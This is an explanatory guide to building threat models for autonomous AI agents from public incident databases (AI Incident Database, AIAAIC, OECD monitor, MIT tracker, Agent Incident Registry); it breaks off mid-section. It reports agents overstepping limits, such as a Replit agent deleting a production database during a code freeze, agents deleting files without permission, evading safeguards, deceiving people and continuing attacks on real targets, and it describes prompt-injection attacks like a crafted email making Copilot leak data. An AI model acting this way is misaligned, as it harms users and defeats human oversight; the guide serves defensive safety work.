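# Using public AI incident databases to build threat models for autonomous agents

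## What incident databases and threat models are

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. A threat model is a structured account of how harm could happen, covering who or what acts, what they act on, by what path, and with what result. Engineers and researchers write threat models so they can test a system for a particular failure and guard against it before it happens.

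Incident databases can inform threat models for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through tools such as email accounts, code editors and payment services. Designers who rely on imagination alone will miss some of the ways agents fail, and past incidents can reveal some of these. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this among the uses of incident information, along with preventing repeats, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends both threat modelling to find vulnerabilities and incident reporting to gather more evidence, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

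### Origins in aviation

The idea of an incident database comes from civil aviation, which has long kept shared databases of accidents and lesser mishaps, including the findings of expert investigators. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that AI developers had no similar shared record, so companies kept repeating the same mistakes. He partly credited aviation's safety to its practice of studying its own failures, and cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That fall also reflects decades of improvements in safety systems and training, so it doesn't show how much the databases contributed.

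McGregor's other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, adopted both the archive and the numbering. One of McGregor's examples shows how he expected engineers to use the database. In incident 36, a picture of a woman on the side of a bus led an automated system in China to shame her for jaywalking. He wrote that an engineer building a self-driving car should learn from this that such pictures confuse image recognition, and include them in the car's safety tests.

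Aviation is an imperfect guide, however, because aircraft operate in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for almost anything, and even the term "AI" has no settled boundary. The AI Incident Database therefore decides what to admit using rules that it extends as new cases arrive. Its evidence is also thinner than aviation's. The material comes mostly from news and trade media and seldom from formal investigations, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public sources usually lack an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and its browser history. This makes it harder to establish why an agent failed than what happened.

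### Reports and records

A report is a source document about an event, such as a news article, a company statement or a court filing. A record is the database's own entry for the event, to which its editors attach one or more reports. The AI Incident Database's term for a record is "incident ID". Incident 3, for example, covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 and had 18 reports as of 2020.

The distinction between incidents and reports matters most when counting incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, instruct editors to add a later source about the same event to the existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator then investigates, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the original obstruction. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, followed a similar rule when they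 built a registry devoted to agents. They gathered 602 candidate entries from 17 kinds of source, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records. Without the merging, the registry would have looked almost a quarter larger. McGregor observed that heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both, so the number of reports does not by itself show how serious an incident was.

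Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a collection of publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not rule on every factual claim. Anyone who relies on a record therefore has to read the reports behind it. A stable identifier, which the database never reuses for another record, makes this possible. One example is AIR-2025-0061 in the registry of Kumar and colleagues.

### What counts as an incident

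In the broadest sense, an incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The main databases differ on what counts as causing or nearly causing harm.

In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Its editors decide whether the system played a part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as near harm if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts its power. It usually isn't near harm if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard was part of the system.

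The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
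- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards. A year later, the OECD kept both definitions in the reporting framework set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

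An invented case shows the difference. A company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. The agent misreads an invoice and orders a transfer of £40,000 to a stranger's account. A clerk at the bank finds the payment odd, telephones the company and stops it, and nobody loses any money. The AI Incident Database could admit this as an incident, since a person outside the system broke the chain. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard. Small changes to the story move it again:

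| What happens to the £40,000 | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches the stranger's account | Incident (harm) | Incident (harm to property) |
| A bank clerk stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| The agent's own payment limit blocks the transfer | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| A researcher shows in a test that the agent would pay the stranger | Normally an "issue" | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

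In the AI Incident Database, an "issue" is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category because submissions that did not qualify as incidents had piled up in the review queue. They included at least nine reports about Israeli facial recognition systems at Palestinian checkpoints, which the editors were holding back until they learned of a misidentification.

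For someone writing a threat model, the payment that the clerk stopped is nearly as informative as the one that went through, because the agent made the same error with the same permissions. A search limited to events the OECD classes as incidents would miss the stopped payment, but a count of losses must leave it out. To separate these uses, Kumar and colleagues mark whether each event involved realised harm, which a real party suffered, or only a demonstrated capability, a harmful action that someone showed to be possible.

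*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the line between an incident and a near miss as unresolved across the field, and finds that most policy-oriented definitions match the OECD's. Borrowing aviation's terms can cause confusion, because an "incident" in aviation is closer to what the OECD calls a hazard than to what it calls an incident. In aviation, an "accident" involves death or substantial damage, while an "incident" is a less serious event that raised the risk of an accident.

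### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal someone gave it, usually through tools, and takes some steps without a person approving each one. Ezell and colleagues describe it as a system that accomplishes tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world". In one of their examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

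Definitions differ on how much freedom a system needs to qualify as an agent. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for AI that plans and acts "with little to no human oversight". Kumar and colleagues also register copilots that wait for a person's approval. A coding tool that asks for approval before every command could therefore appear in their registry but fall outside the Singapore definition. This is a reason to look at how much the system did in the incident and give little weight to the product's label.

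### Two senses of "threat model"

In computer security, a threat model describes an adversary, a path and an asset: someone who wants to do damage, the way in, and the thing worth protecting. *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026), which concerns agents in future mobile networks, writes this out formally. A threat is a triple

τ = (E, a, δ)

in which E is the adversary, a the asset and δ the impact. The adversary in turn has a level of capability (passive, active or insider), some knowledge of the system, and one or more means of access, such as the agent's prompt, its memory or its tools. The attack crosses a trust boundary, a point at which material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system.

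A case from June 2025 fits the formula well. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on the malicious content. The adversary is anyone able to send the email, the asset is the data that Copilot can read, and the impact is a loss of confidentiality. The technique is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads redirect what it does. Kumar and colleagues record the case as a demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer.

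The next month, a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. This case does not fit the formula. Data was lost, but nobody attacked anything, so E has no value. An analyst could enter the agent itself as an "insider". That would describe its access correctly, but it would not explain why an agent that no attacker controlled would delete the database, or under what conditions it might do so again.

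Questions of this sort belong to the other sense of "threat model". AI safety researchers use the term for a story about how a given danger unfolds, according to Dougherty and Pfau's *Threat Models (AI)*. In many of these stories, the danger comes from the system's own conduct. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides the story into a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final). Shah argued that researchers need the risk model to find solutions at all, and the development model to make those solutions apply to real systems. He also thought the field did not yet have compelling examples of either.

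The same form of account also applies to harms far smaller than extinction, such as a deleted database. In both cases, some feature of the agent's training, instructions or permissions leads it to act in a certain way, and that action causes damage.

Threat models for agents need both senses. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 92 are no-adversary failures, in which an agent did something harmful or nearly harmful without an attacker triggering it, and 87 of those involved actual harm. That proportion is high partly because of how such failures come to light, and it doesn't measure how often agents fail. InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, consists entirely of attacks, so an agent could pass them all without being tested for failures like the Replit one. Leaving out attackers would be as bad a mistake, because the threat model would then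 miss cases like the Copilot email.

Some threat models are deliberately narrow. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven threats from agents inside companies but sets aside whether the underlying model is aligned, meaning whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. This scope is sensible for designing access controls, which should hold whether or not the model is aligned, but it gives testers little help in predicting when an agent will overstep its instructions.

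Real cases can also fit both senses. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) observed that researchers routinely separate misuse, in which humans do bad things with AI, from misalignment, in which AI does bad things on its own, and he proposed dropping the distinction. Prompt injection partly supports his view, since an attacker supplies the instruction and the agent follows it. Ezell and colleagues trace such an event to both the malicious web page and weak filtering of the agent's inputs, and each cause suggests a different fix.

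### From records to threat entries

A threat entry is a numbered item in a threat model that describes one path to harm and the evidence for it. An entry based on the Replit case might read "An agent with write access to live data deletes it during a freeze, without any attacker", and cite AIR-2025-0061 as evidence. A catalogue is a collection of such entries, either kept in-house by a company or published for general use. Two published catalogues are MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Both classify risks or techniques, as Kumar and colleagues note, while incident databases collect events, so somebody has to connect the two.

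The practitioner first chooses which databases to search, selects the cases that involve agents, and classifies each one by its harm, its cause and what the agent did. The practitioner then groups similar cases into one threat entry and cites each record by its stable identifier. Before anyone acts on the entry, the practitioner checks how much the evidence supports.

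## Which databases to search and how they gather their records

Practitioners can find cases for a threat model in five main public sources. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor cover all kinds of AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new labels to the AI Incident Database's records. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which Kumar and colleagues built, is the only one of the five devoted to agents.

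The largest source has almost forty times as many records as the smallest, mainly because the sources count different things. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AI Incident Database, based on copies made on 17 June 2026. The OECD's *AIM* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on its public page in November 2026, while AIR had 487 records in September. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MIT tracker had 1,366 incidents in March 2026.

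| Source | Who runs it | What gets in | What one record stands for | Latest size found | Who classifies | Main skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Specific events of alleged harm or near harm | An event or traceable episode | 1,505 (June 2026) | Human editors | English-language news, wealthy countries, well-known companies |
| AIAAIC | An independent public-interest project | Incidents and controversies about AI, algorithms or automation | An incident or controversy | 2,249 (June 2026) | Human editors | Probably cases that caused a public row |
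| OECD monitor | OECD | News that language models judge to show harm or plausible harm | A cluster of news articles | About 18,935 (November 2026) | Language models | Whatever the news is covering |
| MIT tracker | MIT, with software from Arcola AI | The AI Incident Database's incidents | An AI Incident Database incident | 1,366 (March 2026) | Language models | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| AIR | Enkrypt AI | Disclosed events and vulnerabilities involving agents | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 487 (September 2026) | A rule engine and human reviewers | Security researchers who publish a lot |

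### The AI Incident Database's entry rules

Editors build each record in the AI Incident Database by hand. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports over 750 incidents, roughly double the total from less than two years earlier.

Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check five things before creating a record: whether a specific event took place, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was actual harm or a credible near harm, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. Material that fails may become an "issue" or be left out. Under their guide, editors should also normally reject material such as failures that occurred only in testing, demonstrations of a security flaw that nobody exploited, and broad claims that nobody can trace to particular events.

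These rules classify two well-known agent cases from 2025 differently. The Replit deletion is an incident because the agent destroyed real data. The Copilot email would normally be an issue because researchers only demonstrated the attack. Someone who searched only the incidents could conclude that agents delete things but rarely fall for hidden instructions. A failed attack on a real target can still count as an incident if it came close and an outside intervention, a failed step or an unrelated circumstance stopped it. A probe that the system simply blocked does not count.

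The rule that usually excludes events contained by a system's own safeguard creates a larger gap for anyone studying agents, because it leaves contained misconduct under-represented in the database. If the Replit agent's account had lacked permission to delete anything, the agent could have made the same attempt, but the editors would probably have rejected the case.

A threat model built from the database can underestimate how common misconduct is, because most failed attempts are missing. It can also underestimate how well safeguards work, because the database holds more of their failures than their successes.

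A looser entry rule would only partly solve the problem, because companies have little reason to publicise an action that their software blocked. AIR accepts near misses, but nearly all of its failures without an adversary involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues note that disclosures rarely cover controls that worked. Specialist collections of agent misconduct are more promising, such as those from METR (which evaluates AI models) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a UK think tank). A company that already runs agents can also check its own logs of blocked actions.

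The database's sources limit its coverage further. Atherton and McGregor expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations. That last gap probably matters more for agents than for self-driving cars, which crash on public streets. When an agent working on a company's internal files fails, only a few employees may see it.

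### AIAAIC and public controversy

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy", and its inclusion of controversies accounts for much of how it differs from the AI Incident Database. It began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open collection. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so some of its records concern software that is nothing like an agent.

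Anyone can submit a case to AIAAIC through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it against the criteria in the repository's user guide. They are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a lack of openness about a system contributed to a backlash, so a record can document a public controversy without establishing that anyone was harmed. AIAAIC is therefore a good source for failures that customers noticed and complained about, but probably a poor one for technical failures that caused no public embarrassment.

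These collections are broad, so searching them involves screening out irrelevant records. Wang and colleagues pulled 950 candidate records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database and checked each against its news sources. They rejected 135 because the subject was not an agent by their definition, for example because it was speculative or existed only in research, and another 52 because the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm.

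About two-thirds of the 950 candidates came from AIAAIC, but the search favoured that database. AIAAIC stores the name of each system in a separate field, and Wang and colleagues used that field to compile the list of agent products they searched for. AIAAIC's large share therefore doesn't show that it covers agents better.

### How the OECD monitor turns news into entries

The OECD's monitor relies on software where the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC rely on editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day:

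1. Event Registry, a commercial news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
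3. Language models then classify every article separately from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details such as harm type and country. It works from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

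The OECD does not independently verify the information in the articles, and its description of the process includes no human check before an entry appears. Before November 2024 the monitor used older machine-learning methods. The OECD is still relabelling the entries from that period, so differences between earlier and later entries may reflect the change in method.

The advantage is speed. On 9 November 2026 the OECD monitor had an entry about a law professor whose lecture notes Anthropic's Claude deleted during a routine editing task. He later recovered them. A record of a small, ordinary failure like this is useful to someone modelling threats from file-editing agents, but it might take much longer to reach a hand-built database.

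The process also lets in many entries that are useless for building threat models for agents. The next day's entries included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The models labelled both as hazards. The OECD defines hazards broadly, and a language model can find a plausible route to harm in most news about AI.

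### Two entries about agents

Entries that look relevant can harm a threat model more than irrelevant ones, which are easy to discard. Two of the monitor's entries about agents show how.

One of the OECD's entries, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, names no victim, product or date, because software generated it from a general article about attacks involving agents. It still looks ideal at first, because it is labelled "AI incident" and its summary mentions agents with broad access, malicious prompt injections and data breaches. The generated explanation for the label is that the article covers "actual experiments and ongoing attacks". An editor at the AI Incident Database would have stopped at the first of the five questions, because nobody can tell which event the entry describes.

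The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* records nearly 700 cases as a single incident. The entry gathers news coverage of a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which collected cases of chatbots and agents ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. Some of these systems deleted emails and files without permission.

The individual articles also received different labels. The models classified one, from The Cool Down, as a hazard on the grounds that it reported no direct harm, and classified the other fourteen as incidents. The majority label prevailed, but the agreement gave it little extra support because all the articles retold the same study.

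A count of entries would give these two the same weight, although one contains no identifiable event and the other contains hundreds. Both are still useful as leads. A practitioner can follow the second entry to the study itself and cite individual cases from it.

The monitor's dates cause a further problem. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. One entry dated 10 November 2026 concerns an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health department website in June. The November news was that the prime minister had announced an AI regulator in response. At the AI Incident Database, an editor would add that announcement to the record of the original breach. A search of the monitor by date finds the breach five months late, and a count may include it twice.

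Changes in the number of entries are hard to interpret for the same reason. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes and finds that press attention shifts among them. A rise in entries about agents could mean agents are causing more trouble or journalists are more interested in them.

### What the MIT tracker adds

The MIT tracker also relies on a language model, but the model's errors are less serious. Arcola AI's software reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and classifies each incident by factors such as cause, intent, timing and severity of harm. Human editors have already decided that each record describes a specific event, so the model can put an event in the wrong category but cannot list a general article as an incident.

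This makes the tracker a convenient way to filter the AI Incident Database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most of the database's own records have only the basic fields, without the optional categories. MIT reports that the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the supporting article has not yet been published, and MIT advises users to treat the patterns as indicative.

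The tracker also shows that little of the AI Incident Database concerns agents acting on their own. The largest category is malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. Only 2% of incidents happened before a system's deployment, as one would expect because the database excludes most test failures. The tracker's overall percentages therefore provide very little information about agents, and anyone using it should filter the incidents first.

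The tracker contains no events of its own, so a case that appears in both the tracker and the AI Incident Database has only one source. Citing the tracker as confirmation of the database's record would be a mistake.

### AIR and the security researchers behind it

AIR fills much of the gap that the AI Incident Database leaves around security flaws. Of its 487 records, 199 are responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities and 86 are research demonstrations. Only five of these 285 records, which make up 59% of the registry, involved realised harm. Most of the other 280 would count at most as "issues" under the AI Incident Database's rules. The remaining 202 records in AIR are attacks or attempted attacks seen in the wild, and failures with no adversary.

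To enter AIR, a case needs a source that the curators have retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. When Kumar and colleagues froze the data for their paper, another 52 leads were in quarantine because they lacked such support. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, and tricks that only make a chatbot say something it shouldn't. It includes 44 records of physical systems that don't use generative AI, which someone interested only in software agents would need to filter out.

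A rule engine proposes the classifications and a curator reviews them, according to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026). For the paper, a second person checked all 487 records with the existing labels visible. This check could catch mistakes, but it couldn't show whether two people would classify the records alike if they worked independently.

AIR's contents depend heavily on who publishes, and Enkrypt AI itself warns that the counts do not show who gets attacked. Kumar and colleagues looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. One independent research site, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of them. Removing that site's records raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and removing those of the ten largest publishers raises it to 40%. If a prolific researcher spends a year testing coding agents, AIR will gain many records of flaws in coding agents, whether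 or not attackers target those agents.

The paper's authors work for Anaconda, a software company, and disclose that it sells agent-security products. Anaconda therefore benefits if agents seem dangerous, and the authors acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on how they collected and coded the cases. The quotations and links are some protection because readers can check any record against its source, but choices about what to leave out are harder to check. A planned corrections process, independent of Anaconda, was not yet running when the authors froze the data.

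AIR's records are still the most convenient of the five for modelling agents, because they include fields such as the agent's autonomy and how an attack began. Anyone who wants to reuse the whole dataset should check the terms first. In September 2026, Enkrypt AI asked people to contact it before reusing the dataset in full, and said that an open licence would accompany the paper.

### How much the databases overlap

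Wang and colleagues compared AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database using incidents whose titles contained the word "agent", and concluded that neither database was enough alone. They found 20 such incidents in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Six were in both, leaving 30 different incidents. Searching only AIAAIC would have missed ten of these, and searching only the AI Incident Database would have missed 14.

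In principle, the same figures could be used to estimate how many incidents both databases missed, using a method from ecology called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count how many have marks. If a third do, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

Here the databases are the two catches. AIAAIC's list contained six of the AI Incident Database's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If it also contained 37.5% of all such incidents, its 20 titles would imply a total of about 53:

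N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

in which n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of incidents they share, and N is the estimated total. Since the lists hold 30 different incidents, about 23 would be missing from both.

The method works only if being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. That isn't true here, because both databases depend largely on the media. They will probably both include a failure that makes headlines around the world, and may both miss one that appears only in a local paper or a company forum.

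Suppose there are 220 incidents, 20 famous and 200 obscure. Each database picks up half of the famous ones and 5% of the obscure ones, which gives it 20 records. On average, the two databases will share five famous incidents and half an obscure one. The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 5.5, or about 73, which is a third of the true number. The estimate misses most of the obscure incidents because neither database had much chance of finding them.

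Other problems push the estimate up by reducing the overlap found between the databases. This test would miss an incident that is in both databases but has "agent" in only one of its titles. Differences in entry rules have the same effect. Because the errors run in both directions, 53 isn't reliable even as a minimum. The counts are also so small that one more shared incident would lower the estimate to 46, and one fewer would raise it to 64.

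The figure of 53 could only be an estimate of incidents with "agent" in the title. Wang and colleagues confirmed 695 agent incidents in the same two databases, using a broader search and a definition that includes many chatbots. They also found much less overlap, with only 29 duplicates between the databases among 979 records, or about 3% of the distinct records. Incidents with "agent" in the title may have received more press coverage, which would bring more of them into both databases. The team may also have missed some duplicates with different descriptions.

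It makes sense to search both databases without trying to calculate how many incidents both missed. AIR isn't an independent third source either, because its curators search existing incident databases for leads and rely on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events abroad.

### Matching the source to the threat

The best database for a given threat depends on how an incident would become public. A practitioner should ask who would notice the incident and who would publish it, then start with a database whose entry rules cover that kind of case. Any additional database should collect its cases in a different way, so that it might include cases the first one missed.

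| Threat | Start with | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks an agent through hidden instructions | AIR | The case lists of MITRE and OWASP |
| An agent damages data or spends money with no attacker involved | AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | AIR's no-adversary failures |
| An agent breaks its instructions but a safeguard stops it | The METR and Centre for Long-Term Resilience collections | The company's own logs |
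| People use AI for fraud or manipulation | AI Incident Database, filtered with the MIT tracker | AIAAIC |
| A failure that came to light in the past few weeks | OECD monitor | The original articles behind the entry |

A company whose agent pays its suppliers would need at least two of these searches. An invoice with hidden instructions that redirect a payment is an attack, and security researchers are most likely to have published a similar case, so AIR is the place to start. If the agent simply misreads an invoice and pays the wrong person, the customer or supplier who lost money is more likely to complain to the press, so the case is more likely to be in AIAAIC or the AI Incident Database. When a search finds nothing, the practitioner should check whether the database would have included such a case before treating the threat as unlikely.

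## Finding and selecting cases that involve agents

An empty result can also mean that the search used the wrong words. AIAAIC lists the Replit deletion under the title "AI coding assistant deletes company database". The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, which gathers incidents that editors have tagged as involving agents, lists the same event under a title about a "Replit Agent" that executed "unauthorized destructive commands". A title search for "agent" would find only the second record. Because the titles share no meaningful words, a practitioner who found both records could easily count them as two events.

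A written selection procedure reduces both risks. It has five steps:

1. Define the conduct, by writing down what an AI system must have done for a case to count.
2. Search by several routes, because each one misses different cases.
3. Remove duplicates, and decide what counts as one case.
4. Read the sources behind each remaining candidate and screen it against written criteria.
5. Read a random sample of the records that the search passed over, and count the relevant ones.

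Wang and colleagues worked in much this way when they assembled their 695 agent incidents. Their numbers show how much each step removes:

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Both databases in full | 3,754 |
| Found by at least one search route | 979 |
| After removing 29 duplicates | 950 |
| After screening out 255 | 695 |

### Defining the conduct

Wang and colleagues define an agent as a system that perceives inputs, reasons about them with some autonomy, and acts towards goals a user sets. This suited their comparison of the same failures at low and high autonomy, but it is too broad for most threat models. For example, it covers an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. A study of autonomous agents would naturally start with the 242 of their 695 incidents in which the system took the lead while the user delegated the task,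 approved proposals or watched. In the other 453, the user took part in each of the system's contributions.

Atherton and McGregor set a narrower test for the "AI agent systems" tag. Editors should apply the tag when there is evidence that a system carried out several consequential steps through tools, permissions, delegated authority or external systems. Access to a tool isn't enough, and neither is a product's marketing. They also ask editors to describe the authority the system exercised, such as deleting files, sending messages or starting transactions.

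Verbs like these define the cases better than the noun "agent" does. A company whose agent pays its suppliers might look for cases in which "an AI system moved money, tried to move money or changed payment details, and no person approved the action". Two incidents that Wang and colleagues describe would qualify. In one, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones. In the other, an attacker reached the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and planted instructions that made the agent move about $106,200 out of a wallet. A case in which a chatbot gave a customer the wrong bank details and the customer then paid would not qualify, because a person made the payment.

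This distinction removes 107 of AIR's 487 records. Kumar and colleagues judged that the agent itself acted in the other 380. Of those removed, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and someone merely elicited a response in two. They flagged this judgement as debatable in 113 of the 487 records, so a practitioner should expect hard cases and write down a rule for each. For example, when a system automatically fetches material from a web address, they treat this as the agent's own action if the request had consequences and no person chose to make it.

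### Search routes

Wang and colleagues found candidate incidents in three ways. They took product names from AIAAIC, checked more than 400 of them by hand, and searched for incidents involving the 98 that met their definition of an agent. They also collected every incident tagged "agentic" and every incident with "agent" or "bot" in its title.

Each of these methods misses some cases. A list of products will miss a bank's in-house tool or a newly released product. Tags work only where editors have applied them, and Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to research missing system tags whenever they revise an older record. Titles often name the product without using the word "agent". For example, neither "agent" nor "bot" appears in the titles of two incidents under the AI Incident Database tag: Google's Antigravity deleting a user's entire drive (incident 1433) and Claude Cowork deleting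 a folder holding 15 years of family photographs (incident 1441). Searching for "bot" also returns many incidents in which a chatbot only talked.

Searching incident descriptions for words that describe what the system did would help with all three problems. Editors at the AI Incident Database write a description of about 500 characters for each incident, covering what happened and how AI contributed. For the payments agent, useful search terms would include "transferred", "purchased", "refund", "wallet" and "without permission". Such a search will return many irrelevant records, but it can find relevant incidents even if nobody called the system an agent.

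A practitioner can also use one relevant case to find others. The AI Incident Database has a page for each developer, product and type of system, listing the incidents in which it appears. For example, a practitioner who starts from the Replit deletion can use the page for code assistants to find incident 1671, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly deleted most of the files in a company founder's home directory. Two names that appear on each other's pages share an incident but may have no other connection.

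### Duplicates and the boundaries of a case

The simplest duplicates are several reports about one event, which the AI Incident Database attaches to one record. Deciding where one event ends and another begins is harder.

Atherton and McGregor call a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. If Replit's agent deleted another customer's database in the same way, that would be a variant. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS, but Cursor is a different product, so the editors could at most link that event to the Replit one as "related incidents". Variants should stay in a threat model as separate cases because they are evidence that a failure recurs.

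Deciding how many records a campaign should have is more difficult. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a coordinated operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They usually prefer separate records when sources independently document different victims, dates or mechanisms. A campaign and one event within it can each have a record, and the same report can support both, so adding up records may count some harm twice.

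The AI Incident Database's agent records show how much the unit varies:

| What happened | Records |
|---|---|
| A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets | 1 (incident 1263) |
| Three Claude models compromised real companies during cybersecurity evaluations | 3 (incidents 1627 to 1629) |
| Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions online during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | 1 (incident 1633) |
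| Criminals used AI for extortion, North Korean job schemes and ransomware sales | 1 (incident 1201) |

Recording the three Claude cases separately preserves an important difference that a single record could easily have obscured. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real, while an internal research model stopped once it recognised this. However, the three cases share a developer and an outside evaluation partner, and Anthropic disclosed them on the same day, so they are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than three failures at unconnected companies would be.

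AIR's rules for separating records differ slightly from the AI Incident Database's. To reduce 602 candidates to 487 records, Kumar and colleagues compared identifiers, sources, quotations, titles, and combinations of vendor and date, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. A campaign gets one record however many victims it had. A vulnerability and its later use by attackers get separate records only if the later event has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm. If a researcher published a flaw in a payments agent in March and thieves exploited it in June, AIR would probably have two records, while the AI Incident Database would have an issue and an incident.

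Anyone combining databases therefore needs their own definition of a case. A workable rule is that one case is one system, or one group of systems working together, pursuing one course of action. A separate column can record any shared origin, such as a campaign, an evaluation or a company disclosure. Under this rule, the three Claude evaluations are three cases with one origin, and incident 1201 splits into at least three cases. Anyone merging records should also keep all the original identifiers. Kumar and colleagues preserve the link from each candidate to its final record, which lets other people check a merge and undo it if it was wrong.

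### Matching reports by software

Software can shorten the slow work of comparing every new report with every existing case. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database.

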